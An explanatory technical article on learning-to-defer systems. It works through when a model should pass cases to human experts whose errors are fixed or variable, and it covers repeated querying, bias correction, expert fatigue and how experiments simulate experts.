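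When experts all receive the same advice, they may agree even if it is wrong. The hotline study avoided this problem by using calls from before the county introduced its risk model. In later records, screeners might agree because they all saw the same score, and a new model trained on their decisions could learn the old model's mistakes as if they were expert knowledge. Checking whether one screener dominates the predictions wouldn't reveal this, because the score could influence all of them.

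An organisation can preserve independent judgments by asking experts to record a decision before they see any advice, as participants in the apartment experiment did. It can then store the first decision, the advice and the final decision. This takes extra time, but it lets an analyst tell whether experts already agreed on a case or the algorithm's advice led them to agree.

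## When should a system defer to an expert whose answers vary?

A system should hand a case to an expert when the expert is more likely than the system's own model to get it right. An expert whose answers vary may well be more accurate than the model, and asking that expert several times about the same case can make the result more reliable. Asking a perfectly consistent expert again adds no information, but the system can avoid that expert's mistakes if it can recognise the cases where they happen.

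Researchers call handing over a case deferral, and they call training a system to do it learning to defer. The basic rule is

defer when P(expert is right | recorded features) ≥ P(model is right | recorded features)

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that no rule based on the same features makes fewer errors than deferring whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right. The expert may know things that the records omit, but the only information the rule requires about the expert is their success rate on cases with those features. If the expert's time costs something, the system should defer only when the expert's advantage over the model is larger than that cost.

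### Learning the rule from one answer per case

A developer could train one model to predict the right answer and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a single model that has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer". The outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, and the system does whatever has the highest probability. For each training case, the penalty is

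−log p(right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

If the expert was wrong, the second term is zero, and the model can lower its penalty only by giving the right answer a higher probability. If the expert was right, the model can also lower its penalty by giving "defer" a higher probability, so the two outputs compete.

To see why this leads to the deferral rule, take a group of cases with the same recorded features. Suppose "yes" is the right answer for 75% of them, "no" is right for 25%, and the expert is right on 80%. The average penalty is

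−0.75 × log p(yes) − 0.25 × log p(no) − 0.8 × log p(defer)

The three weights add up to 1.8, and the penalty is lowest when each probability equals its weight divided by that total. This gives 0.42 for "yes", 0.14 for "no" and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers. Dividing all three weights by the same total doesn't change which is largest, so a flexible enough model with enough data will defer exactly when the expert is right more often than the best single answer.

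The penalty depends only on whether the expert's recorded answer was right, so one answer per case is enough. If the expert got 800 of 1,000 similar cases right, the model learns a success rate of 80% for that kind of case. But the records would look the same if the expert had an 80% chance on every case or was certain to be right on 800 and wrong on the other 200. They can't show how likely the expert is to be right on any particular one of these cases. (The method also needs the right answer to each training case, which has to come from somewhere other than the expert.)

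A system can also learn which member of a team to defer to from records with only one answer per case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) use records in which each case went to one randomly chosen expert. They train a model to predict whether a given expert will be right on a given case, then assign cases within each expert's capacity. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

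Training a single model both to predict the answer and to decide when to defer lets it concentrate on the cases that the expert gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's method can strengthen this focus by giving less weight to predicting the answer in cases the expert got right. In 200 simulations with simple linear models, setting that weight to zero made the system 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training two separate models.

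Specialising helps when the expert is reliably good at one group of cases, as the simulated expert in that test was. It would also help with the fixed expert, who always errs on the same 20% of cases, because the model would train on exactly the cases it needs to handle. With the variable expert, who errs at random on 20% of occasions, the model would discard four-fifths of its data for no gain, because the remaining cases would be a random sample.

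Alves and colleagues also object that if a model neglects the cases its experts usually handle, it will do badly on them when those experts are off duty. They therefore train the two parts separately.

### The two experts beside a model

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on every kind of case. Both experts are right 80% of the time overall, so either expert would be better than the model if the system had to use the same decider for every case. The table shows how accurate the system can be with each expert.

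| How the system decides | Variable expert | Fixed expert, bad cases recognisable | Fixed expert, bad cases not recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Expert alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Deferral rule | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Deferral rule, with a majority of three answers from the expert | 89.6% | 95% | 80% |

If the records show which cases the fixed expert gets wrong, the system sends only those to the model. The expert is right on the other 80% of cases, and the model is right on three-quarters of the 20% it receives, so the system is right on 95% overall. There are no particular cases that the variable expert reliably gets wrong, so the system always defers to that expert.

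The fixed expert's advantage disappears if the records omit what distinguishes the cases the expert gets wrong. If the hospital doesn't record how loudly patients speak, for example, the doctor who misjudges every soft-spoken patient appears to be right 80% of the time on every kind of patient, and the system defers on all of them.

Recording patients' voices would let the system send quiet patients' cases to the model. The same information can harm a model that imitates the doctor, because that model can learn the doctor's mistake. A deferral system benefits because it learns from the right answers as well as the doctor's.

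Knowing roughly which cases the expert gets wrong also helps. Suppose the records can be used to pick out a group of 40 cases in every 100 that includes all 20 the expert gets wrong. The expert is right on only half of that group, so the system gives it to the model, which is right on 75% of it, or 30 cases. The expert always gets the other 60 right, so the total is 90%. If the group were 80 cases, the expert would be right on 75% of it, the same as the model, and the system's accuracy would be back to 80%.

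### Asking again

The variable expert's answers improve with repetition because the errors are independent. Two or three answers out of three are right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The system needs a third answer only when the first two disagree, which happens 32% of the time, so it needs 2.32 answers per case on average.

The system can save more of the expert's time by counting the model's answer as a vote. If the model's errors are independent of the expert's, the model and the expert's first answer agree on 65% of cases, and the system can accept those answers. On the other 35%, it asks the expert again and takes the majority of the three answers. This method is right 88% of the time and needs an average of 1.35 expert answers per case.

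A system that considers only single answers may miss this benefit. Suppose each expert answer costs 6% as much as an error. The total costs for 100 cases, measured in errors, are

- 25 for the model alone
- 26 for asking the variable expert once (20 errors plus 6 for the expert's time)
- about 20 for letting the model vote and asking again only when it disagrees with the expert (12 errors plus 8.1 for the expert's time)

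The deferral rule, with this cost included, would never consult the expert, although a system that could ask twice would find it worthwhile.

These gains are an upper limit for an expert who is right 80% of the time on average and more often than not on every case, because real experts' errors are not independent from one showing to the next. For example, take the two imaginary radiologists who both flip on 21% of mammograms. Using the majority of three readings would raise accuracy from 88% to 96% for the one who is equally unsure about every mammogram. The one who is certain about most mammograms and tosses a coin for the rest would stay at 79%, because the majority of three coin tosses is no more accurate than one toss.

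Asking an expert again can reduce accuracy. In the cue model, when 70% of the cues point to the wrong answer, an expert is right only 16% of the time, and the majority of three answers would be right about 7% of the time.

Repeating a question also takes time, because the expert first has to forget the earlier answer. A hospital can't wait months to ask again about an emergency patient, but it could ask a colleague instead. Three fixed experts who get unrelated cases wrong would reach 89.6% by majority vote, the same as three answers from the variable expert. If they all got the same cases wrong, they would stay at 80%. Fingerprint examiners fall between these extremes, because a colleague repeats some of an examiner's false exclusions, but fewer than the examiner does. If a system has only two conflicting answers from one expert, it can keep the one the expert was more confident in.

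### Correcting an expert's answers

A system can sometimes use an expert's answer without accepting it as it is. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. An ordinary deferral system would judge it by its uncorrected errors and might never consult it. Their system learns to adjust the answer:

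final prediction = expert's answer + correction(expert's answer − model's prediction)

Before it asks the expert, the system uses past answers and outcomes to choose the correction function. The function can subtract a constant, move the expert's answer part of the way towards the model's prediction, or make a larger adjustment when the two are far apart.

Correcting an expert's bias and averaging repeated answers remove different parts of the error. The clinician whose tumour outlines are 3 mm too wide on average has a mean squared error of 25 mm², of which 9 comes from bias and 16 from noise. Subtracting 3 mm from every outline removes the bias and leaves 16. Averaging four independent outlines of each tumour reduces only the noise and leaves 9 + 16/4 = 13. Doing both leaves 4. A known, consistent bias is therefore easier to fix than random variation, because correcting it takes none of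 the clinician's time.

Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert may look too expensive before the system has learned how to correct the answers. If the system then stops asking, it never learns. Montreuil and colleagues therefore give experts the benefit of the doubt while the system is uncertain about them. They compared their method with seven others that use answers unchanged, on one artificial stream of data and three based on weather records. Its total cost, including fees for consulting experts, was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best alternative. As the fee rose to 50 times its original level on one stream, the system went from consulting an expert on 96% of cases to 0.1%.

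The "experts" were simulated sensors and machine-learning models that the researchers had stopped training. Such a model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors resemble the fixed expert's more closely than most people's errors do. Correction would help less with people whose errors are mostly random.

When a decision has only two possible answers, a system can correct the expert by reversing the answer. If the system can recognise the cases the fixed expert always gets wrong, reversing the expert's answers on them makes it right every time, compared with 95% of the time if it gives those cases to the model. Reversing the variable expert's answers would make them worse, because that expert is right more often than not on every case.

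### How experiments represent experts

Deferral experiments need experts' answers to many thousands of cases, and researchers usually simulate those answers. The choice of simulation affects how useful deferral appears to be.

#### Fixed error rates

In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a simulated expert classified tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. The expert's chance of error depended only on whether the tweet was in African American English. When the expert was worse at those tweets, the system was right 92.9% of the time, compared with about 89.5% for a model alone.

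Within each group of tweets, this expert is again the variable one, equally likely to err on every tweet. The system can therefore gain by learning which tweets in a group the model is likely to get wrong, but the expert's errors have no such pattern to learn. A researcher who used such an expert to test the value of repeating questions would overestimate it, because real experts tend to repeat their errors on the same cases.

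Another common design makes the expert's strengths too easy to find. Mozannar and Sontag also simulated experts who recognised some categories of photograph perfectly and guessed at the rest, which separates good cases from bad as clearly as possible, much like the fixed expert with recognisable bad cases. Alves and colleagues argue that such experts are too simple, since people's errors probably depend on the difficulty of each case. They simulated fraud analysts whose error rates vary with many features of a bank account application and with a model's risk score. This is more realistic, but the data include every fact that affects the simulated analysts' errors, whereas a real analyst may also be misled by something nobody recorded.

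#### Answers from a pool of people

Researchers can also simulate an expert from real people's answers. Mozannar and Sontag used photographs that were each labelled by about 50 people, and drew one label at random to represent an average person. This simulated expert was right 95.2% of the time. Their system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a system with separately trained models.

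Simulating an expert by drawing each answer at random from a pool of people makes disagreement between them look like inconsistency within one person. Suppose eight of ten people always call a photograph a cat, correctly, and the other two always call it a dog. The simulated expert is right 80% of the time and changes the answer on 32% of repeats, although none of the ten would ever change theirs. Asking this expert three times and taking the majority answer appears to raise accuracy to 89.6%. That is a fair estimate for asking three different people from a large group with the same mix, but asking one person three times would not improve accuracy.

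*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) divides such labels into three groups and treats each group as an expert. The system learns as it works, but it gets feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right, so it makes some choices at random to keep learning about experts it would otherwise ignore. In another of the paper's experiments, it chose at random half the time at first and 3% of the time by the 100,000th case.

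With the three groups of labels, Dang and colleagues' system was right on 65.2% of photographs to which the researchers had added random visual noise. A simpler system that picked an expert at random whenever the model was unsure was right on 61.5%. Individual experts were right 58% to 80% of the time when Dang and colleagues' system consulted them, compared with 35% to 43% when the simpler system did. But the researchers had added errors to the human labels so that each expert was good at only a few categories. The experiment therefore shows that the system can find such differences, but it doesn't show that people's abilities differ that much.

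#### Stored answers

In their mathematical analysis, Dang and colleagues treat an expert as a function that gives one answer for each input. If the expert changes over time, the input includes the time. Storing an expert's answer has the same effect, because the system gets the same answer each time it looks it up.

Using stored answers causes no bias if the system asks once about each new case, because 80% of the variable expert's answers will be right whether they are stored or fresh. But a test of repeated questions would find no benefit from asking again, since the system would get the same stored answer each time.

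Reusing stored answers can also make a system look more accurate than it is, if it is trained and tested on the same cases. Suppose it memorises which 20 of the variable expert's 100 stored answers are wrong, gives those cases to the model and defers to the expert on the rest. It will appear to be right 95% of the time, because all 80 of the expert's stored answers are right and the model gets 15 of the other 20 right. If the expert then answers the same cases afresh, only 64 of those 80 answers will be right. With the model's 15, the system will be right 79% of the time, compared with 80% if it had deferred every time.

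#### Experts who are always right

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. Their system weighs the risk of a wrong answer against the delay to later questions. It learns how reliable the language model is from the experts' reviews. The researchers assume that the experts are always right, to keep the mathematics manageable.

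A system that treats an expert's answers as always correct makes two errors when the expert is right 80% of the time. First, if the model is right 75% of the time, the system expects deferral to raise accuracy to 100%, when it would raise it only to 80%. Second, the system counts the model as wrong whenever the expert disagrees. On two-way questions with independent errors, that model would agree with the expert only 65% of the time, and a model that is right 95% of the time would agree 77% of the time. The system would therefore underestimate both models and send too many questions to the expert.

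### When experts tire or improve

An expert's reliability can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms at workshops. They correctly cleared 82.7% of the normal mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If a model correctly cleared 75% of the normal mammograms at any hour, a system should defer to the radiologists in the early morning and rely on the model in the late morning.

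Mou and colleagues' deferral rule takes time into account, comparing the model's chance of being right with the expert's current chance. One version of their system learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a sequence of cases. Another uses a neural network with a memory, which also takes into account whether the expert's recent answers were right.

The researchers tested this on photographs, using the accuracy of three real annotators over a session of 200 answers. The table shows the system's accuracy with simulated experts whose accuracy followed each annotator's pattern, and the gain when the researchers replayed the annotator's actual answers.

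| Annotator | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with memory | Gain with simulated answers | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

The gains with real answers are reassuring because the simulation ignored how hard each photograph was. But they are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 6.0 points for the first annotator and no clear gain for the third. A bigger limitation is that the researchers worked out each annotator's pattern from the same 200 answers they replayed, so the test can't show whether the person would tire in the same way in another session.

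Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. Without any feedback about the expert's answers, the system lost at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the simulated expert departed from the pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't tell when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check whether the expert has recovered.

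Some simulations assume that an expert tires at the same rate however many cases the system defers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that fatigue depends on workload. One of its simulated experts starts out right 90% of the time, improves to almost 100% after about five cases, and then declines towards 70%. Because each deferral affects how reliable the expert will be on later cases, the system has to take those cases into account when deciding whether to defer.

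For example, suppose an expert is right on 90% of the first 50 cases and 70% of the next 50. The average is 80%, so a system that ignores fatigue would defer all 100 cases to this expert rather than use a model that is right 75% of the time. Deferring only 50 cases and leaving the rest to the model would give 82.5%. If fatigue depends on the time of day, these should be the first 50 cases of the day. If it depends on workload, the system can defer the 50 cases the model is most likely to get wrong, whenever they arrive.

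Zhang and colleagues report that their system was more accurate than existing methods at every level of human involvement they tested. But in both training and testing, the experts tired according to the same type of formula and recovered only between sessions, so the tests did not cover, for example, a radiologist who feels better after a lunch break.

### Experts who know why they received a case

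In all of these experiments, the experts were simulations, machine-learning models or people whose answers researchers already had, so none had to respond to being chosen by the system. Mou and colleagues think their method must be tested with real clinicians or moderators before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions.

An expert who knows that the system deferred a case because the model's confidence was low may take more care over it. The expert may also become more cautious. A fingerprint examiner, for example, might call more comparisons inconclusive. If the system keeps the easy cases, the expert faces one difficult case after another. Zhang and colleagues' formula counts every deferred case as equally tiring, but Mou and colleagues note that fatigue may depend on difficulty.

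Deferral also changes the order in which experts see cases. Asylum judges and loan officers tend to follow one decision with the opposite one, especially when the case is close. A system that sends an expert mostly close cases could therefore strengthen this effect, and the expert's past success rate would no longer reliably predict how well they do on the deferred cases.

Showing the expert the model's answer can also make the expert less accurate. An expert who would be right 80% of the time alone, but copies a 75% accurate model on half the cases, is right 77.5% of the time. Agreement between the expert and the model would then be weaker evidence that the answer is right, so the system could no longer rely on it to decide when to ask again. Montreuil and colleagues avoid such effects by assuming that asking for an answer doesn't change it. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, but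 a doctor who learns that the system reverses some of their diagnoses may start to diagnose differently.
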